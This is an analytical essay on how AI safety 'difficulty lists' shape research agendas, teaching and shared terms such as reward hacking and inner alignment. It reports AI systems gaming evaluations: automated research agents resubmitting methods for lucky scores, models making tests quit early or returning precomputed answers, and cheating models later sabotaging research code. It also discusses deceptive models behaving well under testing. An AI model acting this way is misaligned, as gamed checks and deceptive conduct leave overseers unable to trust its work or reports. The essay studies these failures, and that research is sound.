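Laboratories now publish their own agendas. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists concrete technical work that people can do today to prevent future catastrophes. Members of the company's Alignment Science team wrote it by describing problems they thought important and sorting them into broad categories. They wanted research that AI developers would find useful for making their future systems safe, and they warn that the list isn't comprehensive.

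A company is well placed to judge what its engineers would use, and outsiders could otherwise spend years on a method that doesn't fit how developers train models. But the rule gives less weight to research that developers would rather not have, such as evidence that they should stop. It also reflects what one team happened to be thinking about.

Funders can use lists of problems to set which proposals they will consider, as well as to recommend research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, and its *Our priority research areas* gives two challenges that bring a proposal within the project's scope. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt to. The other is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Most technical alignment research could fit under one of these, so the hard choices come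 when people compare applications.

UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a fund of over £15 million. The total later passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* also names Anthropic as a backer. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so researchers who chose a problem because of this money can't count on more of it.

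Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was quicker to offer large sums for specific topics. In February 2025 it asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million. The Singapore Consensus, which researchers from several countries drew up after a conference that April, offered no grants. It favours work that rival companies and countries would all want, and divides this work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after their release. Research that rivals agree on is easier to share, but it may not be the most important.

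A grant's influence is easier to trace than a paper's because the funder knows which projects it paid for. But some of those projects would have gone ahead anyway, and researchers can redescribe their existing work to fit a call for proposals. Yudkowsky argues in item 40 of *AGI Ruin* that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad, which is a more basic problem. He is slightly more hopeful about promising to pay large sums for good work once someone has done it. Researchers could then ignore the funder's list and choose their own problems, but someone would still have to recognise good work.

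### Severity and expected gain

A list of the worst problems can be a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose problem A has an importance of 10, and a fixed block of work has a 1% chance of solving it. Problem B has an importance of 3, but the same work has a 20% chance of solving it.

| Problem | Importance | Chance of solving it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 0.20 | 0.6 |

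Problem A ranks first by severity, but work on B has six times the expected gain, so someone with only one block of work to allocate should choose B.

This doesn't mean that everybody should work on B. Suppose that several teams have to choose at the same time and that each team on B has an independent 20% chance of success. A second team adds less than the first, because it only helps if the first one fails. If n teams are already working on B, one more adds

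3 × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ.

The ninth team adds about 0.101 and the tenth about 0.081. A first team on A would add 0.1, so the tenth team should work on A instead. This is the argument for MIRI's interest in neglected problems. It also shows a weakness of any popular list, since all its readers get the same advice but can't learn from the list how many others have followed it.

The chances of success are hard to estimate. A researcher can judge the chance of solving problem B from similar projects, but there may be none for problem A, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% or 10% chance. If A's true chance were 10%, its expected gain would be 1 and it would rank first.

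### Problems on which researchers can appear to succeed

The best-known attack on this way of choosing problems is item 38 of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky claims that the enormous problems of alignment are out of reach, and that the field consists of people who went to work in it anyway. He thinks almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success. Because he believes the field can't recognise real progress, he expects that a billion dollars in funding would mostly produce noise and drown out what little progress others were making.

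A rule that favours problems ready for experiments is open to this charge, because such problems are also the easiest to publish on. Silva found that 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of AI ethics papers. One would expect this result if Yudkowsky were right, but also if honest researchers preferred problems they can measure, so it doesn't establish whether he is right.

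Suppose that the 20% in the example above is the chance that researchers will *believe* they have solved B, and that only some of their solutions work. B's expected gain falls below A's 0.1 if fewer than one in six of these apparent solutions works. Somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might well accept a figure that low.

But the same doubt applies to A. If only a tenth of the apparent solutions to either problem are real, both gains shrink by the same factor and B still comes first. The ranking reverses only if success on A is much easier to trust, but success is probably harder to trust on a problem that nobody can test. Item 38 therefore gives good reason to expect less from the whole field and to care about how it checks results, but little reason for a typical researcher to move to a harder problem.

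Yudkowsky could also reject how the example measures value. If everybody dies unless somebody solves A, then solving B alone achieves nothing, and scoring it 3 when A scores 10 is misleading. Amodei and colleagues would presumably answer that their problems are early forms of the serious ones, so work on B is a start on A. Whether that's true depends on the problem. A method that stops a robot from hiding dirt might also stop a more capable system from hiding evidence, or it might work only because the robot isn't clever enough to get around it.

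### The concrete problems in real deployments

Another criticism is that the listed problems don't describe how real systems go wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of the five problems.

The examples for safe exploration are two fatal crashes in which people failed to use an existing safeguard. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after failing to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber's managers could review its test drivers' behavior, but investigators found that they rarely did, and blamed an inadequate safety culture. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a truck's white side from the sky and drove into the truck. The driver could have overridden the system, but he relied on it too much and didn't react.

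As an example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss a contest to improve Netflix's recommendations, for which the company released customer data and was sued over privacy. The harm came from the company's decision about what to trade for accuracy, rather than from an agent's accident. They add that building a model can itself cause harm, for example to poorly paid workers who label disturbing material.

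Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson learned from official guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new cancer drug on evidence from 55 patients, 4 of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. No doctor was ever confident enough to use Watson on patients, and the centre closed the programme.

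Some of these cases fit their categories badly. The Tesla's failure to see a white truck against a bright sky looks more like distributional shift than like trying a risky action in order to learn from it. The Netflix example concerns a data release, which wasn't the kind of accident Amodei and colleagues had in mind. They said that privacy, fairness and policy were important but that they were leaving them to others. Raji and Dobbe picked their cases by hand, so the cases can't show how often failures have social rather than technical causes. They concede that the existing vocabulary captures a range of the problems that arise in practice.

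The Uber case is still a serious warning against using the list as a research agenda. A researcher who read only the technical description might have proposed monitoring drivers, which Uber already had a way to do. More research on that safeguard would have done little to protect the woman killed in Tempe if nobody looked at the monitoring results.

Raji and Dobbe's remedy, to involve more of the people affected and pay attention to power, is harder to turn into an agenda. Roytburg and Miller report a common complaint that such recommendations are too vague for engineers to act on. The complaint is fair about the general advice, but some of the findings are specific enough to act on. For example, researchers could measure whether managers review recordings of their test drivers, and try to improve this.

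### Ten failures as targets

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic went beyond suggesting experiments and gave AI systems a list of problems to work on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

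Each failure came with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the method had closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if the model's score on even one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

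Five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour at a time and shared their results. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they helped with almost every failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

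Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares automated researchers with 28 human ones, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on every failure. The difference was especially large on deception, where the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is easier to interpret, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

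The agents sometimes tried to score well without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents also built training data that imitated a benchmark. In these cases the AI researchers were reward hacking, much as Yudkowsky says human researchers in the field do. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

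A benchmark also captures only part of the problem it stands for. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the study used several for each failure. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and described the benchmarks as objective. The later version drops "reliably" and "objective" and restricts the title to failures that are already well characterised. The change is sensible because the study gives no evidence about problems that nobody knows how to measure.

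If the results hold up, they change which items on a list deserve a human researcher's time. A problem with several good benchmarks takes little effort to work on, so people can do more good by building benchmarks for the problems that lack them. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, and Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher then has nothing to optimise. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI systems from what people knew about the previous one. Such a model would in effect produce difficulty lists, and researchers could check its forecasts against the record of past generations before relying on it for the next.

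## Teaching newcomers

Research agendas mostly serve people who can already tell a good problem from a bad one. A teaching list is a difficulty list used to help newcomers learn to do this. It has to give them a first outline of the subject in an order they can follow, warn them about mistakes others have made, and prepare them to find problems that aren't on the list.

Yudkowsky thinks veterans' warnings matter more in alignment than in other fields. In item 37 of *AGI Ruin*, he describes how a young scientist usually ignores the veterans, fails, and becomes a veteran. The founders of AI had no veterans to warn them. In their proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, they expected a significant advance that summer on problems such as language, abstraction or self-improving machines. They were wrong, but they lived to find out. If the first major failure of alignment kills everyone,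 nobody will learn that way, so Yudkowsky urges newcomers to become cynical veterans right away. A list can give newcomers a veteran's warnings before they fail themselves, but it can also pass on the veteran's errors.

### Recognising, applying and producing

A person can know a difficulty well enough to recognise it, to apply it to a new proposal, or to come up with it unprompted. One such difficulty is item 31 of *AGI Ruin*, the warning that developers can't rely on the visible behaviour of an AI that might be deceiving them.

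A student might read about a model that gives humane answers in a safety interview because it has worked out that bad answers lead to retraining. Recognising this as item 31 takes little more than memory.

Applying it is harder. Suppose a developer proposes to give a model slightly more autonomy after every month of good behaviour. The proposal doesn't mention deception, so the student has to notice that a model seeking autonomy for its own purposes would also behave well for a month, and that a clean record therefore can't distinguish it from a trustworthy model. The student should also notice when the objection doesn't apply, for example because the model is too weak to know that its behaviour is being recorded.

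Teachers can easily forget to test whether students know when an objection doesn't apply. Suppose a teacher sets ten proposals, four of which are vulnerable to deception by the AI. A student who answers "it might be deceiving you" every time catches all four but raises six false alarms. A student who objects to four proposals and is right about three has probably learned more.

A student who has read item 31 can no longer show that they could have thought of it on their own, perhaps by asking what the results of a safety test would look like if the system knew about the test. A teacher could leave the item off the list and ask what is missing, but the student would then know that something is missing.

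### What Yudkowsky says a list can't teach

Yudkowsky doesn't intend *AGI Ruin* as a first outline of the subject. In item -3, he says that anyone who doesn't already understand orthogonality and instrumental convergence needs a different introduction.

In item 39 of his list, Yudkowsky writes that he worked out the difficulties without prompting, and that he has little hope of getting real alignment work from people who waited for a persuasive argument. He doesn't know how to train the ability to notice lethal difficulties, but he suspects it is related to security mindset, which is roughly the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. In item 41 he adds that a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written the list from scratch. The same ability would let that person find and fix the list's mistakes, and he is sure it contains some.

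He is almost certainly right that reading isn't enough, just as reading a list of complications doesn't make someone a surgeon. He says he tried very hard to replace himself and failed, which gives some support to his claim that he can't train the ability. But he is only one teacher, and a better method might exist.

Yudkowsky's weakest claim is that nobody else could have written the list, which he infers mainly from nobody else having done so. Commenters replied that several researchers could have written it but had better things to do, and one mentioned having made a somewhat similar list. Another, evhub, matched some of the items to earlier publications and offered five problems that the list had left out, "just off the top of my head". One was that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to its training process, however good their tools for reading the model are. Yudkowsky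 answered that he had been trying to list more central difficulties, but that many people could benefit from a list of a hundred less central ones.

That exchange is some evidence that other people can come up with alignment difficulties. It doesn't quite meet the standard of item 41, because evhub was answering a request. Hardly anyone could meet that standard in public, though, since any classroom exercise or challenge is also a request.

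In other comments, one experienced reader didn't feel they had learned much from the list compared with what they already knew, and another reader wrote that Yudkowsky's bluntness had led them to make different life decisions. Both reactions could easily be typical of their kind of reader, since an expert has less to learn from a list than a beginner does, and a list can motivate someone without teaching them much. But people who comment on a long post about extinction are an unusual sample, so the thread can't show how common either reaction was.

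### Summaries and courses

Teachers and other readers have tried to make the material easier to learn. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* rearranges Yudkowsky's items under short headings, such as "We can't just build a weak system". It is clearly better than the original as a first outline, but two of its changes matter to learners. It says that security mindset can be taught, whereas item 39 of the original says only that the missing ability is probably related to security mindset. The summariser also removed the example of an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, after a reader worried about how policymakers would react. That cut also removed Yudkowsky's test for alignment schemes, which is a useful exercise in applying the material.

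Courses usually spread the difficulties over several weeks. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group with no work outside the weekly meetings, has separate units on outer alignment (whether the goal that developers specify is the one they intend) and inner alignment (whether the trained system adopts that goal). In the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook by the French centre CeSIA, each concept builds on earlier ones, according to the course directory *Self study*. That structure suits beginners better than a numbered list, because beginners can't easily tell which items on a list depend on others.

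BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course from one of the field's largest training organisations. It takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two or three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours with about eight others and an expert. The course surveys the main open problems, but BlueDot organises most of the material by type of solution: training safer models, detecting danger, understanding how models work and limiting the harm they can do. In the last unit, participants choose a focus and write a one-page plan.

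Arranging a course by remedy helps students find jobs, since teams and fellowships tend to specialise in one remedy. But one difficulty can affect several remedies. A model that hides its intentions can defeat both training and testing, and a student who studies these in different weeks might not notice that they share this problem. It would help to give students a short list of difficulties at the end of the course and ask them to check every remedy against it.

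*Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* describes how a software engineer came away with "a working map" of the field and changed what they were working on after the unit on interpretability. A first outline should do this, though this is one person's experience. Participants who want to produce something can go on to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, where the result can be as modest as a blog post.

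### Trying to break a proposal

Another way to teach difficulties is to have learners find them. In an exercise called the alignment game tree, a group proposes a solution to alignment, looks for a way to break it, patches it and tries to break it again. For instance:

1. Someone proposes training an AI on human ratings of its answers.
2. Someone else objects that the AI will learn to give answers that merely look good to the raters.
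3. The group adds a second AI to point out errors that the raters would miss.
4. Somebody objects that the second AI might be wrong in the same way as the first, or might have reasons not to report what it finds.

A student who reaches step 4 has met several standard difficulties and knows which proposals they threaten. But beginners may be satisfied with a bad patch, so they need an expert or a list to find out what they missed.

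The alignment researcher John Wentworth used this exercise when he trained about a dozen people at MATS in 2022. *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022) also describes two days of learning to predict what he would say about a proposal, then a third day of the same exercise with Yudkowsky. Participants also argued in small teams and changed projects often. Wentworth estimates the programme saved the median participant about three years, but he describes his views as highly subjective and tentative.

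That estimate is questionable because Wentworth judged progress by the quality of participants' project ideas, and they had just spent two days learning what he would object to. They may have become better researchers, or better at proposing things he likes. An outside judge who didn't know which ideas came from his students could have helped to tell which had happened.

### What experiments on learning show

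Research on memory gives fairly good reasons to make students produce answers. In *The Generation Effect*, Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) pooled 86 studies comparing how well people remember material they generate, for example by completing a word, and material they read. Generating the material improved memory by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generated the material would do better than about 66% of those who read it.

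In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read short passages about science, then either reread a passage or write down what they remembered, without feedback. Students recalled more of a passage they had reread after five minutes (81% versus 75%), but less after a week (42% versus 56%). A newcomer who rereads a difficulty list can therefore feel well prepared and still forget most of it.

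*Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) pooled 122 experiments on whether the benefit of practising recall carries over to new questions. It found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations over rereading and similar activities. The benefit was larger for questions that asked students to apply what they had learned or draw inferences from it. It was weak for material they had read but not practised recalling, so practising item 31 probably does little to help students remember item 32.

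The closest match to the game tree is research on attempting a problem before being taught how to solve it. In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Sinha and Kapur (2021) pooled 53 studies and found that students who tried a problem first did better than those who had the instruction first, by 0.36 standard deviations on average. This suggests asking newcomers to try to break a proposal before they read the list, then using the list to show them what they missed.

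These results support practice at recognising and applying difficulties, but open-ended research is very different. The experiments mostly lasted between minutes and weeks and used questions with known answers, so the teacher could explain the correct solution afterwards. In alignment, experts disagree about whether some of the listed problems are real, and nobody can mark an answer that nobody has thought of before. A student could become very good at finding flaws the teacher already knows about without ever finding a new one, so the experiments barely address item 39.

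### Deference to the list's author

Some researchers worry that lists make newcomers defer to the people who wrote them. A newcomer may accept an author's conclusions without being able to defend them, or may reject the conclusions but keep the author's way of dividing up the subject. The division is harder to notice than the conclusions. Someone who hears in their first month that alignment consists of outer and inner alignment may spend years working on one of the two before asking whether the distinction is a good one. Learning the field's terms carries a similar risk.

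One commenter on *AGI Ruin* thought its language made confused ideas easy to express, and urged new researchers not to spend much time absorbing its worldview. Another found many different people convincing and wished for a more stable view of their own. A third suggested printing the text double-spaced and writing a reaction to every sentence, such as "yes, and" or "wait, what?". This takes little effort and makes readers keep track of where they disagree. It also fits Yudkowsky's stated aims, because he wants people who can find his mistakes.

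Critics raised a similar concern about Wentworth's prediction exercise. One thought that alignment research had probably suffered because too many people imagined how Yudkowsky would react to their ideas, which pushed them to think in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth replied that he had designed the exercise to keep participants' views separate from his. When he disagreed with participants, they sometimes answered that they had expected it. This is mildly reassuring, but people can disagree with a mentor about every proposal and still share his assumptions about which questions matter.

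The usual reply to the worry about deference is that people who start from nothing waste years on known errors. Wentworth thinks most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He guesses that about 75% of those from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. People with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent schemes in which the AI infers what humans want from their behaviour, as he did with his own first idea. If he is right, a page listing common mistakes could save newcomers a lot of time.

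But a list can also warn people away from good ideas. When Wentworth's post appeared, evhub replied that the ideas about using AI weren't bad at all, and that each was an entire research topic with open problems. Four years later, Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers that outperformed human researchers' proposals on well-characterised alignment failures. That result doesn't show that the approach will work on a superintelligence, the harder case that worries Wentworth, but a newcomer who had ruled the idea out in 2022 would have missed a productive line of work.

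A teaching list should give the argument against each supposed mistake and say what would make the argument fail. "If you use AI to check AI, explain why the checker would report what it finds" gives students a problem to work on, whereas "Don't use AI to align AI" encourages them to defer to the list. It also helps if newcomers write down their own naive ideas before they read anyone's list. This takes an afternoon and gives them something to compare the list with.

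### What happens to the students

There appear to be no published data on whether reading a difficulty list makes anyone better at finding or judging alignment problems. Training programmes publish figures on participants' careers, but these are hard to interpret. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot and MATS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

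BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. As Thomas-Walters points out, BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many people the figure covers. BlueDot also says it has trained more than 10,000 people and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, so the two figures must measure different things.

The most detailed figures come from an alignment course that ran in 2022. Its organisers looked up what had become of the 342 people they admitted:

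| Group | Number | Share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety when admitted | 18 | 5% |
| Working on AI safety about two years later | 123 | 36% |
| Increase | 105 | 31% |
| Part of the increase who had already wanted such a career | 85 | 25% |
| Part of the increase who had not expressed any interest in one | 20 | 6% |

The organisers credit the course with bringing in about 20 people and speeding up the other 85. At £440 a student, the course cost roughly £150,000, or about £7,500 for each of the 20. That would be very good value if the course was responsible for all 20, but interest in AI grew enormously in those two years, and some of them might have changed careers anyway. The organisers turned away about a hundred applicants, whose later careers would have made a useful comparison.

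MATS has the same selection problem. In one of its surveys, 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. But only 46% of alumni responded, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to enter the field. *Where do MATS alumni go* describes a later survey with 123 respondents, in which engaged and successful alumni were over-represented.

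Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Most programmes are too small for this and would have to pool their data. An organiser from another programme objected that the best three participants often achieve more than the other twelve, and that a comparison at the cut-off would never include them. Randomly choosing among the strongest applicants would avoid that problem, but MATS is unwilling to turn away its best candidates when it expects to have only a few years before AGI.

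Testing directly what students have learned would be much cheaper than studying their careers, and even an ideal study of careers wouldn't show what they had learned. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers either to read a difficulty list first or to try breaking a few proposals before reading it. A month later, everyone would examine new proposals, some sound and some with flaws that the list doesn't mention. Judges who didn't know which group each person was in would count the flaws found and the false alarms.

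## Giving the field a shared vocabulary

When researchers argue, they have to decide whether two differently worded objections are the same, as does anyone counting the flaws that students find in a proposal. A difficulty list can help in three ways. It can name a problem, so that people can mention it without explaining it again. It can make clear what the name refers to, with a definition or a good example. It can also give the problem an item number or similar reference, so that people who disagree know they are disagreeing about the same passage.

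A list can number problems without naming them, as *AGI Ruin* does with most of its items. Naming a problem also doesn't ensure that people agree on what the name means. People still disagree about what "alignment" refers to, though the name has been in use for more than a decade.

### Rating *AGI Ruin* by number

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with each argument in *AGI Ruin* on a scale from "agree" through "unclear" to "disagree", with optional comments. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* presents their anonymous ratings, along with the team's short label and summary for each argument. It labels item 27, for example, "selecting for undetectability", meaning that if developers train an AI against the bad thoughts they can read, they also select for bad thoughts they can't read.

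| Response | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2); human flaws make containment difficult (36) |
| Most disagreement | 4 | A "pivotal act" is necessary (6); nobody can train people in security mindset (39) |
| Most division | 16 | The world can't cooperate to avoid AGI (4); capabilities generalise further than alignment (21) |

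Because the items are numbered, the team could separate claims that are easy to confuse. Most members agreed that some problems might first appear in dangerous systems (item 14), but they were divided on whether many would (item 13). The argument for starting early depends only on the weaker claim, item 14.

Raters also used the numbers to say how their opinions depended on one another. One agreed with item 5, that a very weak AI system isn't enough, "assuming #4". Others agreed with items 8 and 9 provided item 5 was true. Someone who came to doubt item 4 because they were more hopeful about international cooperation might therefore have to change several ratings.

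Separate item numbers can also make one disagreement look like many. Several raters disliked Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act", which means some large task that prevents other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. They accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but disliked the suggestion that a small group would do it with a single dramatic action. Objections to the term, or conditions on accepting it, appear in the comments on items 6, 7, 9, 11 and 30.

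The main flaw in the design was that each rater gave a single score for both whether an argument was true and whether it mattered, so a tally of agreement doesn't separate the two. On eight items, at least one rater mostly agreed but called the argument misleading. Item 26, for instance, is the claim that discovering a system's plan to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a stronger system without such a plan. One rater mostly agreed, but thought the discovery would completely change the public conversation about AI risk.

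Some people rated the original arguments while others rated the summaries, so people rating the same numbered item may not have been judging the same text. The published tables also sort each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't tell whether the same people dissented each time. Eight colleagues also can't represent the whole field. Victoria Krakovna, who ran the survey, later said she had hoped other groups would repeat it, but apparently none did, though a few people asked for the template. She still wanted to see a version with two separate scores.

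### What "reward hacking" refers to

"Reward hacking" is probably the most successful name to come from a difficulty list, but its meaning has moved. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as what happens when a designer's formal objective has a clever, easy solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They called this a generalisation of wireheading, an older term for an agent that tampers with its own source of reward. They gave six ways in which it could happen:

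- The agent sees only part of what matters, so the cleaning robot can close its eyes.
- The system is complicated enough to contain bugs that the agent can exploit.
- The reward depends on an abstract concept learned by a neural network, and the agent finds inputs that fool the network.
- The measure stops tracking the goal once something optimises it, which economists call Goodhart's law.
- The measure feeds on itself. An advertising system that prints popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still.
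- The agent interferes with whatever physically computes its reward, such as the sensor that counts the score in a board game.

These six problems have different remedies. Careful engineering can remove a bug, but it won't turn a bad measure into a good one. Capping the reward can discourage some extreme strategies, but the robot can still close its eyes. In the advertising example, the failure needs no clever behavior at all. Calling all of them "reward hacking" was useful for arguing that they have general causes, but an engineer can't tell from the name alone what to fix.

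Later researchers gave parts of this territory their own names. "Reward tampering" usually means interfering with the process that computes the reward, and "specification gaming" means satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a mathematical definition. Let J be the true average reward that a policy earns and J′ the average reward on the designer's imperfect measure. The measure is hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

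J′(π₂) > J′(π₁), but J(π₂) < J(π₁).

A measure is hackable if a change in policy can improve the score while making the real result worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is available, including randomised ones, any measure that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless the measure or the true reward rates all policies equally. The definition captures the 2016 idea of reward hacking well, but it describes a pair of reward functions, not what a system has done. Almost every practical measure is hackable in this sense, including many that no system ever exploits.

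In laboratory reports from 2025, the term usually refers to language models that cheat on programming tasks. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* describes a model that learned during training to make a program quit early, so that the tests counted as passed. This is clearly the phenomenon that Amodei and colleagues had defined, since the model was rewarded for passing tests and found an easy way to do so that its designers didn't want.

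The 2016 definition fits less well when the cheating happens in a test. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to make a program faster, had instead found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned it. Nobody was rewarding o3 at the time. It might have learned the habit from rewards in training, or it might have assumed that the user wanted a high score. A definition based on defeating the purpose of a measure covers cheating in both training and tests, but the 2016 definition, read strictly, covers only cheating in training.

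Another difficulty is that nobody can identify reward hacking from the code alone, because it depends on what people asked for. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reports that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging research code. The effect was much weaker when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable. But a shortcut that the designer has permitted no longer perverts the designer's intent, so it isn't reward hacking, even if the code is identical.

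By 2026 the term "reward hacking" had become broader in one way and narrower in another. It was broad enough to cover Anthropic's automated researchers resubmitting a method in the hope of a luckier score, which defeats the purpose of the score but is a practice statisticians would recognise from human research. Chen and colleagues, who reported this, also treat sycophancy and reward hacking as separate failures, although by the 2016 definition a model that learns to flatter people because they give flattery higher ratings is hacking its reward. Two laboratories that publish rates of "reward hacking" may therefore be counting different behaviours, and readers can't compare the rates without knowing which ones each laboratory included.

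### Inner and outer alignment

The terms "outer alignment" (setting the right goal in training) and "inner alignment" (getting the system to adopt it) come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper is about trained systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own.

The division was meant to show that a good reward isn't enough. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right anyway. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a goal other than reaching the coin.

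Even this example is open to argument. Running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so one could blame the designers for not specifying which they wanted. Hubinger himself published a clarification of the terms in 2020, and in 2022 Richard Ngo described three ways to frame the distinction.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in December 2022. The title of his post sums it up: *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems*. A little notation helps to explain it. Let G be what the designers want, R the reward, and L what the system ends up pursuing. If the gaps between these behave like distances, then

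d(L, G) ≤ d(L, R) + d(R, G).

Closing both gaps on the right, the inner and the outer, is enough to bring L close to G, but L can also be close to G when both gaps are large. Suppose a parent gives a child a sticker for brushing their teeth each night. The stickers are a poor measure of dental health, since the child could earn one by just wetting the brush. The child may also come to brush from habit, with no interest in stickers. The parent would then have failed at both outer and inner alignment, even though the child brushes their teeth.

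Turner similarly compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a system's thinking but doesn't have to resemble the result. He thinks it is extremely hard to write a reward that stays correct however strongly a system optimises it, and unnatural for a system to care about exactly that reward. In his view, researchers who accept the division take on two tasks they may not need to do.

Hubinger had already conceded much of this in a 2021 post on how to become confident that a machine learning system is safe. He wrote that the terminology wrongly assumes developers will build an aligned model in one particular way, by finding a good objective and then training a model to optimise it. He proposed instead asking developers what kind of system they hope to produce and why their training would produce it.

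Another reply is that the terms can still classify failures even if they make a bad plan. If developers rewarded the bad behaviour in training, they can look for a better reward. If they didn't, they need to find out why the system generalised badly. DeepMind researchers used much the same distinction in 2022 when they separated goal misgeneralisation from faulty specifications. This use of the terms seems right to me, but it is less helpful than it appears, because the coin example shows that a failure can be hard to assign to either category.

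The DeepMind ratings show how much agreement can depend on wording. Item 16, on inner misalignment, was among the most widely accepted, but one rater agreed only that inner alignment doesn't happen automatically and thought the claim as written was more false than true.

### Boundary objects

Sociologists have studied how people can work together without agreeing on what their shared terms mean. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, which depended on scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators. These groups wanted different things, but they shared specimens, forms and maps. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones on the same outline. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that are loose enough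 for each group to adapt but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing.

"Reward hacking" fits this description fairly well. Suppose a model has cheated on a programming test. An engineer wants to remove similar cases from training, an evaluator wants to throw out the score, and a theorist wants evidence about how goals go wrong. All three need to know whether the model cheated, but they don't need to agree on whether it meant to deceive anybody. They can use the term to coordinate because they agree on the part of its meaning that their work shares.

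Star complained in 2010 that people had begun to call almost anything with several interpretations a boundary object. She had meant things that groups use to get work done together. By that standard, the record of what the model did may be a better example than the term "inner alignment". The engineer, evaluator and theorist can all examine the record, but nobody can yet reliably identify a system's goal and check whether it matches the reward.

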